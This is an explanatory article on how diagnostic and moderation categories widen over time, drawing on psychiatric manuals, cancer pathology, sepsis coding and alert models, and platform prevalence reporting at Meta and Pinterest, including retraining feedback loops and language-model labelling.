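This design handles a severe second reader better than most of the prostate studies do, because the same panel judged cancers from all four periods. A quirk of the panel would affect every period and could not by itself create a trend. The results also suggest that drift is not inevitable, even over decades of routine work. This may be because types of lung cancer differ in kind, while Gleason patterns and atypical moles lie on a scale of severity. Similarly, a moderator who sorts spam by the product it advertises might drift less than one who decides how insulting a comment must be to count as abuse.

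The change in small cell carcinoma was large, but it looks more like improved diagnosis than drift. Before 1980 the original doctors missed many cases that the panel later recognised, and afterwards they missed very few. Someone who saw only the number of small cell diagnoses might have concluded that doctors were widening the category.

### Concept creep and the psychiatric manuals

Many diagnoses leave no specimen that researchers can re-examine later. For sepsis, researchers compare billing codes with clinical criteria. In psychiatry, they can compare successive editions of the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), the American Psychiatric Association's list of disorders and their diagnostic criteria.

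The psychologist Nick Haslam uses the term concept creep for the gradual expansion of concepts to do with harm and illness. In *Looping effects and the expanding concept of mental disorder*, Haslam (2016) distinguishes two directions. Vertical expansion adds milder cases of something the concept already covered, and horizontal expansion adds new kinds of case. If moderators start to treat mild insults as harassment, the category expands vertically, and if they add the publication of someone's home address, it expands horizontally. Boundary drift is vertical expansion. A new edition of the DSM is a deliberate change rather than drift, although it may reflect earlier shifts in psychiatrists' views.

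Haslam gives many examples of both. The manual expanded horizontally in 1968, when it added disorders of sleep and eating and a group of childhood behaviour problems, and in 1980, when it added social phobia. Post-traumatic stress disorder, also new in 1980, then expanded vertically. At first, the traumatic event had to lie outside the usual range of human experience and be distressing to almost anyone. The next edition accepted threats to friends and relatives, and witnessing or learning of harm to others. The one after that accepted a wider range of indirect experiences. In 2013, the fifth edition (DSM-5) stopped excluding people from a diagnosis of depression if they had lost a loved one in the previous two months.

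The number of diagnoses is a poor measure of expansion. It grew from 106 in the first edition to more than 300 in a revision of the fourth, but much of that growth came from dividing old categories, which does not by itself extend diagnosis to more people. The second edition, for instance, replaced the diagnosis "sexual deviation" with eight separate ones.

Haslam concluded from examples such as the trauma criterion that diagnostic criteria had tended to loosen over time, but when he and a colleague later looked at how many people met the criteria, they found no overall increase. Fabiano and Haslam (2020), in *Diagnostic inflation in the DSM*, gathered 123 studies in which researchers had diagnosed the same group of people with two consecutive editions. For each disorder, they divided the rate under the later edition by the rate under the earlier one to get a risk ratio, which is above 1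 if more people met the later criteria. They used 476 such ratios to make 123 comparisons for specific disorders. Increases were no more common than decreases, and the average ratio was 1.0.

Both conclusions can be true. Looser wording adds few patients if few people fall between the old threshold and the new one, or if clinicians were already ignoring the stricter rule. Examples such as the bereavement rule are also easier to notice than a criterion that became stricter. The meta-analysis is better evidence on whether new criteria catch more people, because it counts people instead of changes in wording.

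Even when the average ratio is 1.0, the rates of individual disorders can change a lot and the total number of diagnoses can grow. Suppose a new edition raises the number of patients diagnosed with a common disorder from 1,000 to 1,250 and lowers the number for a rare one from 50 to 40. The two ratios, 1.25 and 0.8, average to 1.0 on a logarithmic scale, but total diagnoses rise from 1,050 to 1,290. The method also misses most horizontal expansion, because a disorder absent from the earlier edition has no earlier rate to compare.

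### Whether clinicians apply the criteria in the same way

Clinicians may change how they apply diagnostic criteria even when the criteria stay the same. Many criteria contain words of degree, such as "marked" distress or "significant" impairment, and clinicians have to decide how much is enough. A psychiatrist could begin to count milder distress as "marked".

The studies that Fabiano and Haslam combined could not detect this, because each applied both editions to the same people at about the same time. Suppose researchers in 1990 interview 1,000 people using two editions, and 100 meet the criteria under each edition. In 2015, others interview 1,000 similar people using the next two editions, and 150 meet the criteria under each, because interviewers have become readier to call distress "marked". The risk ratio is 1.0 in both studies, yet diagnoses have risen by half. To detect the change,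 someone would have to show recordings of the 1990 interviews to clinicians in 2015.

Research on autism offers indirect evidence. In 2019 Eya-Mist Rødgaard and colleagues combined studies that had compared people with and without an autism diagnosis. On most measures, including emotion recognition, planning and brain size, the difference between the groups had shrunk over time. One would expect this if people with milder or less typical traits had increasingly received the diagnosis.

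This does not show that clinicians had drifted, however, because the written definition changed during the same period. Asperger's syndrome, for example, entered the manual as a separate condition, and DSM-5 later merged it into a broader diagnosis of autism. Researchers may also have recruited more varied participants, and early studies with small samples often exaggerate differences. A shrinking difference is also a useful warning sign for a flagging system, since newly flagged items should resemble unflagged ones more closely if the category has widened. But it does not show whether the cause was a rule change, a new mix of items or drift in how reviewers apply the rule.

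Patients can respond to a category too. The philosopher Ian Hacking called this a looping effect, in which people come to understand themselves through a new label and their behaviour then changes what the label describes. Haslam suggests, without testing the idea, that a broader concept of disorder could make mental illness seem more ordinary and so encourage people to talk about milder problems and seek treatment, which could broaden the concept further. This resembles a review loop without a classifier, because the wider category changes which cases reach the people who apply it.

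### When severe symptoms become rare

An experiment in Leipzig, reported in *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness*, tested whether the prevalence of severe symptoms affects what people count as mental illness. The researchers first asked 1,031 people in Germany to rate short descriptions of behaviour on a seven-point scale, then chose the 240 on which the ratings varied least. These included clear cases of illness (a person who cannot tell whether things are real or in their mind), ambiguous cases (someone who has few social contacts and tends to withdraw) and healthy ones (someone who smacks their lips while eating).

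Students then decided whether each description was part of a mental illness. The researchers excluded students of medicine and psychology, and the analysis included 138 people. For the 71 in the control group, a third of the descriptions were clear cases of illness throughout. For the other 67, that share held for the first 96 descriptions and then fell in steps to about 4% for the last 72. As clear cases became rare, these students called more of the other descriptions mental illness than the control group did.

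The effect was small and its size uncertain. The odds ratio for the interaction between group and trial was 1.66, where 1 would mean that the two groups changed in the same way. The standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 1.08 to 2.5. The researchers estimated the statistical power at 65%, so even if the true effect were as large as they measured, about a third of identical experiments would fail to detect it. Low power also means that statistically significant effects tend to be overestimates.

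The students also became more likely to call the clearest descriptions mental illness, whereas judgments of the extreme colours in the dot experiments stayed the same. This increase may be noise, because each person in the group with falling prevalence saw only about two clear cases among the last 48 descriptions.

The experiment supports the idea that the Harvard effect extends beyond colours and faces, but it is limited evidence about diagnosis. The participants had no clinical training or written criteria, and they made all their judgments in a single session. The researchers do not know whether clinicians would respond the same way. They suggest that the effect might help explain why depression has not become less common even though treatment is better and more widespread, since as severe cases disappear, people could be counting milder ones. They also speculate that keeping severe symptoms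 such as mania and psychosis in public discussion might limit concept creep.

### When a wider category corrects a mistake

A wider category is sometimes more accurate. Doctors missed half of small cell lung cancers before 1970, so their narrower standard was unsound. Ma and colleagues describe a similar problem with early breast lesions. In four studies, researchers re-examined biopsies that pathologists had called benign and found 136 cases of DCIS. Depending on the study, between 14% and 53% of these later developed into invasive cancer or were followed by it. Follow-up lasted as long as 31 years, and the studies did not single out low-risk lesions, but the figures indicate that the benign label had been falsely reassuring for some women.

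Other additions seem to bring in cases that would have done no harm. The melanoma review found 127 patients whose severely atypical moles surgeons had removed incompletely or with little margin. None developed an invasive melanoma at the same site during follow-up, which ranged from six months to almost thirty years. Greco and colleagues cite estimates that more than 60% of melanomas in situ, and in some groups more than 80%, would never have caused symptoms or death.

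In psychiatry, the benefits and harms are harder to count. A diagnosis may help people make sense of their distress and seek support. *‘Concept creep’ in perceptions of mental illness* cites British research in which a wider concept of mental illness was associated with less stigma. But a wider concept could also lead people to treat ordinary sadness as a disorder, draw resources away from the severely ill, and make the symptoms of the severely ill seem even stranger by comparison.

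Some doctors now want to narrow the category of prostate cancer by no longer calling tumours with a Gleason score of 6 "cancer". In the studies that Semsarian and colleagues reviewed, no more than 6% of men under active surveillance died of prostate cancer within 15 years, and in several studies none did. Yet around half of the men or more eventually had treatment, which can cause incontinence and erectile dysfunction, and some of them had no medical sign that they needed it. Pathologists who oppose the change reply that these tumours look like more dangerous ones under the microscope and share many of their molecular features. They add that up to 30% of men with a low-grade biopsy may have a higher-grade cancer that the needle missed.

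Both sides in this dispute can cite what later happened to patients. Fraud investigators can do something similar if a disputed payment later proves genuine or stolen. Hate speech moderators have much less evidence, because no later event settles whether a borderline comment was hate speech.

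## Sepsis: billing codes, clinical criteria and hospital alerts

Sepsis is life-threatening organ damage caused by the body's response to an infection. Researchers can apply one fixed rule to test results and prescriptions from every year, then compare the results with the diagnoses that hospitals recorded at the time. They cannot diagnose a patient from 2009 afresh, as pathologists can with an old slide. Many US hospitals also use flagging software that alerts staff to patients who may be developing sepsis.

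Sepsis is hard to define precisely in practice because a doctor has to judge whether the patient has an infection and whether it is causing the organ damage. Klompas and Rhee (2016), in *Sepsis and the theory of relativity*, describe an easy case in which a previously healthy person with fever, headache and low blood pressure turns out to have meningitis. Their hard case is an elderly patient with heart failure and dementia who has a slight fever, confusion, breathlessness and worsening kidney function. Doctors often disagree about patients like this, and up to 40% of people admitted to intensive care for sepsis may not have an infection.

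### Two counts from the same hospitals

*Incidence and Trends of Sepsis in US Hospitals* (Rhee, Dantes and colleagues, 2017) counted sepsis in two ways. The first count used the billing codes for severe sepsis and septic shock that hospitals assign when a patient leaves. The second included patients, whatever their codes, if doctors had taken a blood culture and given antibiotics for at least four days (or until an earlier death or transfer), and an organ had begun to fail at about the same time. Signs of organ failure included a doubling of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and a need for mechanical ventilation.

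The study covered 409 hospitals. The trends from 2009 to 2014 are based on 7.8 million stays at the hospitals with older records, which numbered at least 84 in each year. The last column of the table compounds the yearly change.

| Count | Yearly change (95% confidence interval) | Change over five years |
|---|---|---|
| Billing codes | +10.3% (7.2 to 13.3) | +63% |
| Fixed criteria | +0.6% (−2.3 to 3.5) | +3% |
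| Fixed criteria, with raised lactate as a further sign | +3.5% (0.7 to 6.4) | +19% |

If more people had been getting sepsis, both counts should have risen. The gap between them suggests that hospitals were giving the code to patients who would not have received it before.

Some of these patients met the fixed criteria, but hospitals had previously failed to code them. The share of patients meeting the criteria who got a sepsis code rose from 24.9% to 30.5%, too small an increase to explain the whole gap. The study's counts also imply that about 84% of coded patients met the criteria in 2009 but only 68% in 2014. The set of hospitals changed between those years, so this comparison is rough, but it suggests the code had spread to milder or more doubtful cases.

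Some of the newly coded patients probably had mild sepsis that the fixed criteria miss, so those cases were not necessarily mistakes. When doctors reviewed 510 records in full, they found that the criteria had identified about 70% of sepsis cases, and that about 30% of the patients who met them did not have sepsis. The missed cases were mild, and none of those patients died.

The clinical criteria also depend on what doctors choose to do. Lactate, a substance in the blood, often rises in severe illness, but a raised level is recorded only if the patient is tested. Because hospitals were testing for lactate more often, Rhee and colleagues decided in advance to leave it out of their main trend. Blood cultures and antibiotics also depend on doctors' decisions. If doctors became quicker to suspect and treat sepsis, the counts from billing codes and clinical criteria would both rise, and the gap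 between them would understate how far the category had widened.

The change in coding also made treatment look better than it was. Hospital deaths fell by 7.0% a year among coded patients but by 3.3% among patients who met the fixed criteria. This is the Will Rogers effect again, since adding milder cases lowers a group's death rate. Even the smaller fall may partly reflect where people died, because more patients were leaving for hospices. Under the fixed criteria, deaths and hospice discharges combined fell by 1.3% a year, which was not statistically significant.

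### Kidney failure at lower creatinine levels

An earlier study, *Improving documentation and coding for acute organ dysfunction biases estimates* (Rhee, Murphy and colleagues, 2015), came closer to measuring a boundary on a scale of severity. The researchers compared codes for organ failure with laboratory results and treatments for 191,695 stays at two Boston hospitals between 2005 and 2013 in which doctors had suspected an infection. They chose cut-offs strict enough to count as organ failure under almost any definition. For acute kidney failure, a patient's creatinine had to reach at least 2.0 milligrams per decilitre and at least 1.5 times its usual level.

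The average rise in creatinine among patients coded with kidney failure fell from 1.99 to 1.49 milligrams per decilitre. The published totals and percentages also give a rough estimate of who received the code.

| Patients with suspected infection | 2005 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Met the creatinine test and got the code | 1,860 | 2,040 |
| Met the test but did not get the code | 1,280 | 290 |
| Got the code without meeting the test | 990 | 2,880 |

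Hospitals became much better at coding clear cases, but most of the growth came from patients below the cut-off. Assuming each year had the average number of suspected infections, about 21,300, the signal detection criterion (c) fell from roughly 0.68 to −0.06, meaning hospitals became much readier to use the code. Sensitivity (d′) rose from 1.8 to 2.2, so they perhaps also became somewhat better at telling the two groups apart.

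The smaller average rise in creatinine is more likely due to a lower threshold for coding than to a milder mix of patients. The number of patients who met the test did fall by about a quarter, but a milder mix should also have reduced the number of codes, which rose by 72%.

### Payment rules, campaigns and new definitions

Hospitals had several reasons to change their coding deliberately, so a lower threshold is not necessarily boundary drift. In 2007 Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, began to link payments more closely to how ill patients were. Rhee and colleagues note that codes for a low platelet count were the only ones that did not become more complete in Boston. A low platelet count was not on Medicare's list of the complications that raise payments most. This suggests that payment affected coding, though one exception could have other causes.

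The definition of kidney injury changed in the same year. An expert group proposed counting a creatinine rise of 0.3 milligrams per decilitre as the first stage, whereas the earlier standard had required a rise to 1.5 times the usual level. For someone whose creatinine is normally 1.0, the threshold fell from 1.5 to 1.3.

Campaigns such as World Sepsis Day encouraged staff to look for sepsis and record it. The explicit codes for severe sepsis had also entered the US system only in 2002, and doctors and coding staff took years to get used to them. Klompas and Rhee describe a study of Spanish hospitals in which the share of sepsis cases with an explicit code rose from 51% in 2006 to 64% in 2011. Its authors doubted that money was the reason, because Spain has a universal health system.

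Coding can also become less complete. *Population Sepsis Incidence, Mortality, and Trends in Hong Kong* reports that between 2009 and 2018, sepsis rose by 2.8% a year when measured by fixed clinical criteria but fell by 4.0% a year when measured by explicit codes.

None of these studies separates drift from the other causes. That would require doctors to judge the same case histories again years later.

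### From an alert to a new label

The US company Epic Systems sells one of the most widely used sepsis alerts. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports that 125 healthcare organisations were using its first version in May 2025 and 78 were using the second. Each health system trains the second version on its own records, so any change in how staff diagnose sepsis can affect the model.

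Suppose the software flags the elderly patient with heart failure. Her doctor, who might otherwise have blamed her heart for the failing kidneys and waited, orders a blood culture, starts antibiotics and writes "possible sepsis" in her chart. The culture and the antibiotics could make her count as a case under fixed criteria even if she has no infection, and the note makes a sepsis code more likely. The next version of the model may then learn from her record that patients like her have sepsis.

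Studies support parts of this chain. Alerts can change treatment. In a randomised trial in Thailand, described in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when staff had a machine-learning alert, against about 60% with usual care. What doctors write also seems to affect coding. *Think sepsis, write sepsis, code sepsis* examined charts from ten German hospitals and found that only 30.7% of 1,310 severe sepsis cases had the correct code. The odds of correct coding were almost 20 times as high if the chart named sepsis. But doctors are more likely to name sepsis when it is obvious, so the word itself may not have caused the whole difference.

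Evaluations of Epic's model show that clinicians' actions also affect how accurate an alert appears. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested the model's first version on 77,582 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They measured accuracy with the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

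| Predictions included | AUROC | Sepsis cases that reached the alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% |
| Before any sign that staff suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% |

The signs of suspicion were orders for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) explains that the model seemed to be relying on these tests and treatments, which came after doctors already suspected sepsis. The model also had less information early in a stay, which could explain some of the drop.

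The second version did better. Dutta and colleagues ran it on 198,494 hospital visits in Massachusetts in 2024 without showing staff the scores, so its predictions could not affect the diagnoses. Its AUROC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, the definition it was trained on, but fell to 0.75 when they used only predictions made before the first lactate order. Excluding predictions made after orders for blood cultures or antibiotics caused no such drop, possibly because Sepsis-3 onset is recorded as the time of the first culture or antibiotic.

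The definition also changed how many patients counted as having sepsis. In the same visits, 2.9% of patients had sepsis under Sepsis-3, 2.0% under the government's surveillance criteria and 1.2% under a definition based on Medicare's quality rules. A hospital that switched definitions between two rounds of training could more than double the number of positive labels, or cut it by more than half, even if its patients and its doctors' judgments stayed the same.

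### Simulations of retraining on altered records

Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated retraining models on records that the models' own predictions had changed. They used data from 31,269 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital. The models predicted death, which occurred in about 10% of cases. The simulation assumed that a false prediction of death could come true, because doctors who believed it might offer comfort care instead of treatment.

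Whenever a model wrongly predicted death, the program changed that patient's label to "died" with a probability γ, which represented the doctors' trust in the model. Engineers would see a share of deaths equal to

π′ = π + γf(1 − π)

where π is the original share of deaths and f is the false-positive rate. With π at 10%, f at 20% and full trust, the recorded death rate rises to 28% in the first batch of new records. With γ at 0.5 it rises to 19%.

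The researchers then retrained the model and chose a new threshold to give a false-positive rate of 20% on the altered data. A simplified example shows why this fails. Suppose a batch includes 900 patients who would have survived, and the model wrongly flags 180 of them. If all 180 are recorded as deaths, only 720 survivors remain in the data. To flag 20% of those, engineers have to lower the threshold until the model flags another 144. The model now flags 324 of the original 900, or 36%, although its false-positive rate still appears to be 20%. If the model's ranking of patients stays the same and engineers use only the latest batch, the true rate reaches 49% after the second update and 59% after the third.

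Adam and colleagues found that the false-positive rate kept rising when doctors fully trusted the model. It rose more slowly when doctors trusted it less or when engineers also kept the original training data. In one test, false positives increased while the AUROC barely changed, because AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, not on the threshold. Of the remedies they tried, the most effective was leaving every flagged patient out of the new training data.

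They call this a worst-case analysis. It allows labels to change in only one direction, so the widening is built in. Its assumption is extreme for death but less so for sepsis, because a doctor can change that label without any change in the patient's condition. At one threshold, the second Epic model would have wrongly flagged 19.3% of visits without sepsis. If doctors' reactions turned one in twenty of those false alarms into recorded cases, the formula implies recorded sepsis would rise from 2.9% to 3.9% of visits, an increase of about a third.

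An alert can also remove cases from the records. If it prompts treatment that prevents organ failure, the patient never meets the criteria, and a model later trained on those records may learn that the early warning signs were harmless. Akhil Vaid and colleagues simulated this problem for models that predict death and kidney injury, using 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston (Mount Sinai, *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*). A model for predicting death lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one round of retraining, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model correctly leaves unflagged. A new model for predicting death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity if doctors had already been using a model for kidney injury.

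Vaid recommends that hospitals record which patients a prediction has affected. Engineers could then leave those patients out of later training data or check their labels separately. Doctors' idea of the outcome did not change in either simulation, so a model can become less accurate in this way even if reviewers don't change what they count as a case.

### Whether alerts have raised recorded sepsis

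No published study appears to have tested whether sepsis alerts increase recorded diagnoses without a matching increase in cases that meet fixed criteria. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 review, combined 22 studies, only one of them randomised, and looked at deaths and whether staff followed treatment guidelines. Rhee and colleagues measured a rise in US sepsis codes but did not compare hospitals with and without alerts, so their findings can't settle the question.

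Changes in coding may affect models. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that the match between predicted and recorded risk shifted over time for sepsis and delirium, which the researchers had both labelled with billing codes. They suspect that coding practices were responsible, since they had labelled a third condition, kidney injury, with a rule based on laboratory results. They did not test this explanation, and they simulated the models' behaviour using past records.

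A randomised trial could isolate the alert's effect by showing alerts to staff at some hospitals and running the same software silently at others, as in Massachusetts. An alert that prompts cultures and antibiotics can raise both the number of sepsis codes and the number of cases that meet fixed criteria, so doctors who did not know which hospitals had shown the alerts would also need to review a random sample of records, with the billing codes and any mention of an alert removed. If hospitals with visible alerts recorded more sepsis than the others but the reviewers found no more of it there, the alerts would have widened the category.

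## Content moderation: review queues, prevalence counts and rule changes

Social media platforms have no independent test for whether a comment is hateful, only a written policy and the people or software that apply it. Even so, the largest platforms regularly publish figures on how common violations are. Meta has said several times that its figures rose because it had changed how reviewers label posts.

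### What software removes and what people see

In 2020 Facebook began having automated systems look at content first for all types of violation, as it had long done for spam. According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), these systems remove a post on their own when a violation is extremely likely, and reviewers see fewer reports about low-severity posts that few people are viewing. Human reviewers handle content that the technology misses or cannot decide on, and Meta's *How review teams work* adds that each reviewer works through an assigned queue.

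This change took both the worst and the mildest posts out of the queue. If range-frequency theory applies to moderation, removing the worst posts should widen a reviewer's category and removing the mildest should narrow it, so the theory doesn't clearly predict the combined effect.

The choice of queue also affects training. According to Meta, when reviewers spent much of their time on clearly harmless posts, many of their decisions did little to improve the technology. Decisions on doubtful posts improve a classifier more, but they are also the ones that would change first if reviewers changed what they counted as harmful.

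### Counting violations by views

Platforms estimate prevalence, the share of views that went to violating content, by sampling views and labeling the content viewed. Facebook (2019) compares this to measuring a pollutant in the air. A post seen a million times is a million times more likely to enter the sample than a post seen once, and a post that software removes before anyone sees it doesn't count.

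According to Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls over the Calculation and Reporting* (2022), at least two labellers review every sampled item, and a third decides if they disagree. This gives the same result as a majority vote of three, which corrects one labeller's mistake but amplifies a shift in judgement that labellers share.

Ernst & Young examined Meta's figures for the last quarter of 2021 and concluded that the company had calculated them fairly. The firm expressly gave no assurance about the labelling, so its audit could not have detected drift in how reviewers labelled content.

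A fall in violations on the platform gives labellers of random samples little reason to widen their category. If prevalence falls from 0.10% to 0.05%, a labeller who saw about one violation in every 1,000 views will now see about one in every 2,000. The mix of items changed far more in the Harvard experiments, where the share of targets fell from 50% to 6%. Widening is more plausible if the labellers also work on ordinary review queues, or if the sample contains extra high-risk posts. Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, includes extra high-risk posts in its samples. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) reports that this method raised the share of violations among sampled items by a factor of 6 to 11, and that the team then reweighted the results to represent all views.

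### How a wider boundary hides a decline

Suppose posts that violate a policy receive 0.10% of views in one year and 0.05% in the next. During the second year, labellers also begin to count some borderline posts, which receive another 0.03% of views.

| Share of all views | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Violations under the original standard | 0.10% | 0.05% |
| Borderline posts that labellers now count | 0% | 0.03% |
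| Reported prevalence | 0.10% | 0.08% |

Violations have fallen by half, but the platform reports a fall of only a fifth. If the borderline posts had made up 0.05% of views, it would have reported no change. A narrower boundary would exaggerate the improvement. If labellers began to overlook a fifth of the violations, the platform would report 0.04% of views, a fall of 60%.

Guy Rosen, Facebook's vice president of integrity, reported in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) that hate speech had fallen by almost half in three quarters, to about 0.05% of views. Real declines can be about this large, but the true fall could have been larger or smaller if labellers' standards changed during those months.

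Dobi and colleagues give a formula for the effect of labelling errors:

measured prevalence = rθ + f(1 − θ)

Here θ is the true prevalence, r is the share of violating views that labellers catch, and f is the share of other views that they wrongly count. In the example, r is 1 and f rises from 0 to 0.03%. Such a small f matters because nearly all views are harmless. At a true prevalence of 0.1%, an f of 0.1% makes about half of the counted violations false. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the measured prevalence by only a tenth. Pinterest's policy specialists found that the false positives were rarely harmless posts and typically lay close to the policy line, where they would fall if labellers had widened the category.

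If the platform knows r and f, it can work backwards to the true figure:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

But f is hard to estimate when it is this small. If experts check 10,000 harmless views and f is 0.03%, they will find about three errors. Three errors are compatible with any rate from about 0.006% to 0.09%, so the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to about 0.07%.

Rechecking only the posts that labellers marked as violations would be much cheaper. Among 100,000 views in the second year there would be 80 such posts, and experts who still used the original standard would reject about 30 of the labels. Leaving aside the sampling error in the 80, this would put the true prevalence between roughly 0.04% and 0.06%. The check would not reveal violations that labellers had missed, and it would fail if the experts' own standard had widened.

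Automatic alerts would probably miss a slow change. Dobi and colleagues describe a system that alerts staff when prevalence changes by more than a set amount from one week to the next. In three policy areas, the smallest change it could reliably detect was 5% to 6.5% of the usual level. If a widening category added 0.03 percentage points to prevalence over a year, the weekly increase would be about 0.0006 points, or roughly 1% of the level.

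Retraining could then remove most of the widening's effect on reported prevalence. A classifier that learns the wider boundary will start removing borderline posts before many people see them. If it prevents nine-tenths of those views, they fall from 0.03% of the total to 0.003%, and the reported prevalence is 0.053%. The platform now reports almost all of the true decline, even though it is removing posts its reviewers would once have left up. Outsiders might notice more removals but could not easily tell why.

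### Jumps after reviewers were retrained

Meta attributes several reported increases in prevalence to labelling or measurement. Its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* says that better training for labellers raised the figure for violent and graphic content on Facebook, and that the rise did not mean there was more of it. *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* says that an apparent rise in nudity and sexual activity on Instagram came from better measurement, and that views did not increase.

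Meta's next report, *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), again mentions reviewers. It attributes increases in the prevalence of nudity and violent content on both platforms, and of bullying on Facebook, largely to changes in reviewer training and workflows. The one after it, *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), gives the same reason for a rise of about half in the prevalence of nudity on Instagram, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, in the last quarter of 2025.

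These reports are direct evidence from a live system that new labelling practices can move a published figure by about as much as Facebook's reported fall in hate speech. They do not show boundary drift, because Meta changed the training deliberately. The training may have helped labellers recognise violations they used to miss, which would raise d′, or it may have made them more willing to call doubtful posts violations, which would lower c. Meta describes the 2024 change as an improvement in its ability to identify violations.

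Labellers may also have become too lenient before the training, as the low-prevalence effect would predict, and the training may have restored an older standard. Relabelling a sample from before the training would have shown how much of each rise came from the labellers. If policy experts had also labelled the samples from before and after the training under one fixed standard, their labels would have helped to separate better recognition from a greater readiness to label content as violating. No platform appears to have published such a comparison.

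A longer series is hard to interpret, as the figures for violent and graphic content on Facebook show. Those for late 2024 and early 2025 come from Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, and those for 2026 come from Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

| Quarter | Measured prevalence | Meta's explanation for the latest change |
|---|---|---|
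| Q4 2021 | 0.03–0.04% | |
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and efforts to reduce wrongful removals |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely reviewer training and workflows |
| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to detection technology |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The figure rose about sixfold in under five years. Some of the increase reflects what people saw and some reflects how labellers judged it, but no one can tell from the published numbers how much is due to each.

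Since late 2025, Meta has also published its precision, the share of removals and other actions that were correct. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people estimate it by labelling a sample of the posts Meta acted on. If these labellers began to count more kinds of posts as violations, measured precision would rise even if Meta removed the same posts. For example, if 85 of 100 removed posts violate the rules under the original standard and labellers now count another seven as violations, precision rises from 85% to 92%.

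Instagram's precision rose from above 87% in the third quarter of 2025 to around 92% by mid-2026. The new reviewer training, better software or more cautious enforcement could have contributed. Cautious enforcement can also raise prevalence because it leaves more violations up, so precision and prevalence can rise together without the category having widened.

### When a language model does the labelling

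Meta said in March 2026 that its next reports would reflect the use of AI to help measure prevalence. The next report showed that nudity and sexual activity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the fall to language models that closed gaps in enforcement. If the new method began as planned, however, the two figures also come from different labellers.

A new prompt can immediately change how much content a language model marks as violating a policy. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) compared language models with human reviewers on adult content that policy specialists had already labelled. With a prompt designed to minimise false positives, GPT-5 marked 6 percentage points fewer items as violations than a single human reviewer did. With a prompt that balanced false positives and false negatives,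 it marked 15 points more than the reviewer. The test set had similar numbers of violating and acceptable items, so the same change of prompt would have a different effect on ordinary traffic.

An operator can at least record which prompt and model produced each label. Pinterest tries to use a fixed version of its model because the provider can update it. It also periodically runs the same model and prompt on the same set of items to check for technical faults. Nobody appears to have published a repeated test of this kind for human reviewers.

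### Rules that widened and rules that narrowed

Platforms also change their categories on purpose. *Scope Creep* (Mchangama, Fanlo and Alkiviadou, 2023) traced the hate speech policies of eight platforms, including Facebook, Reddit, TikTok and YouTube, from their earliest versions. Early policies banned racist speech or the promotion of hatred. Later ones also banned harmful stereotypes, conspiracy theories and curses aimed at protected groups. The average number of protected characteristics in a policy more than doubled after 2010, and some platforms added caste, pregnancy, veteran status or being a victim of a major event.

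In Haslam's terms, adding protected groups is horizontal expansion, while extending a ban from open hatred to stereotypes is closer to vertical expansion. The study supports its claim that the written policies grew, but it measured wording, not removals. A longer list can add new violations or spell out what reviewers were already removing. Mchangama and colleagues say limited access to platform data prevented them from measuring the effects. They work on a project that campaigns for free speech and favour narrower rules, though others can check the changes in wording.

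In January 2025, by contrast, Meta announced steps to allow more speech. Open Terms Archive, which tracks changes to online terms, reported on 7 January that Meta had removed many hate speech protections, according to a headline listed by MediaWell. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) states that the company then halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States, while prevalence stayed largely unchanged in most areas. By August, Meta reported that it had cut mistakes by more than 75%.

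Both results depend partly on what the company counts. Engadget noted that Meta was taking down less content overall, and a platform that removes half as many posts will make half as many wrongful removals even if its accuracy is unchanged. Prevalence counts only views of posts that violate the current rules. Suppose 0.03% of views were of posts that violated the old hate speech policy, and the new policy permitted posts that made up a third of those views, or 0.01% of all views. If reported prevalence stayed at 0.03% and people saw the newly permitted posts as often as before, 0.04% of views would be of posts that violated the old policy, an increase of a third.

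Companies rewrote the rules in both the long expansion and the 2025 narrowing, so neither shows that reviewers drift. Frequent rewriting also makes drift harder to find, because verdicts from before and after a change are not comparable.

Reddit illustrates how strongly labels depend on rules. Volunteers moderate its thousands of communities, each with its own rules. Some ban medical advice, for example, while others exist to provide it. Ye, Sikka and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Content Moderation*, collected 1.8 million comments from 56 communities over three weeks. The share of comments that moderators removed ranged from zero to 21.7% across communities. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, about 72% of the removed comments were not offensive. A classifier trained on removals from many communities learns a mixture of their rules, and if one community changes its rules,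 the change will look like label drift in the combined data.

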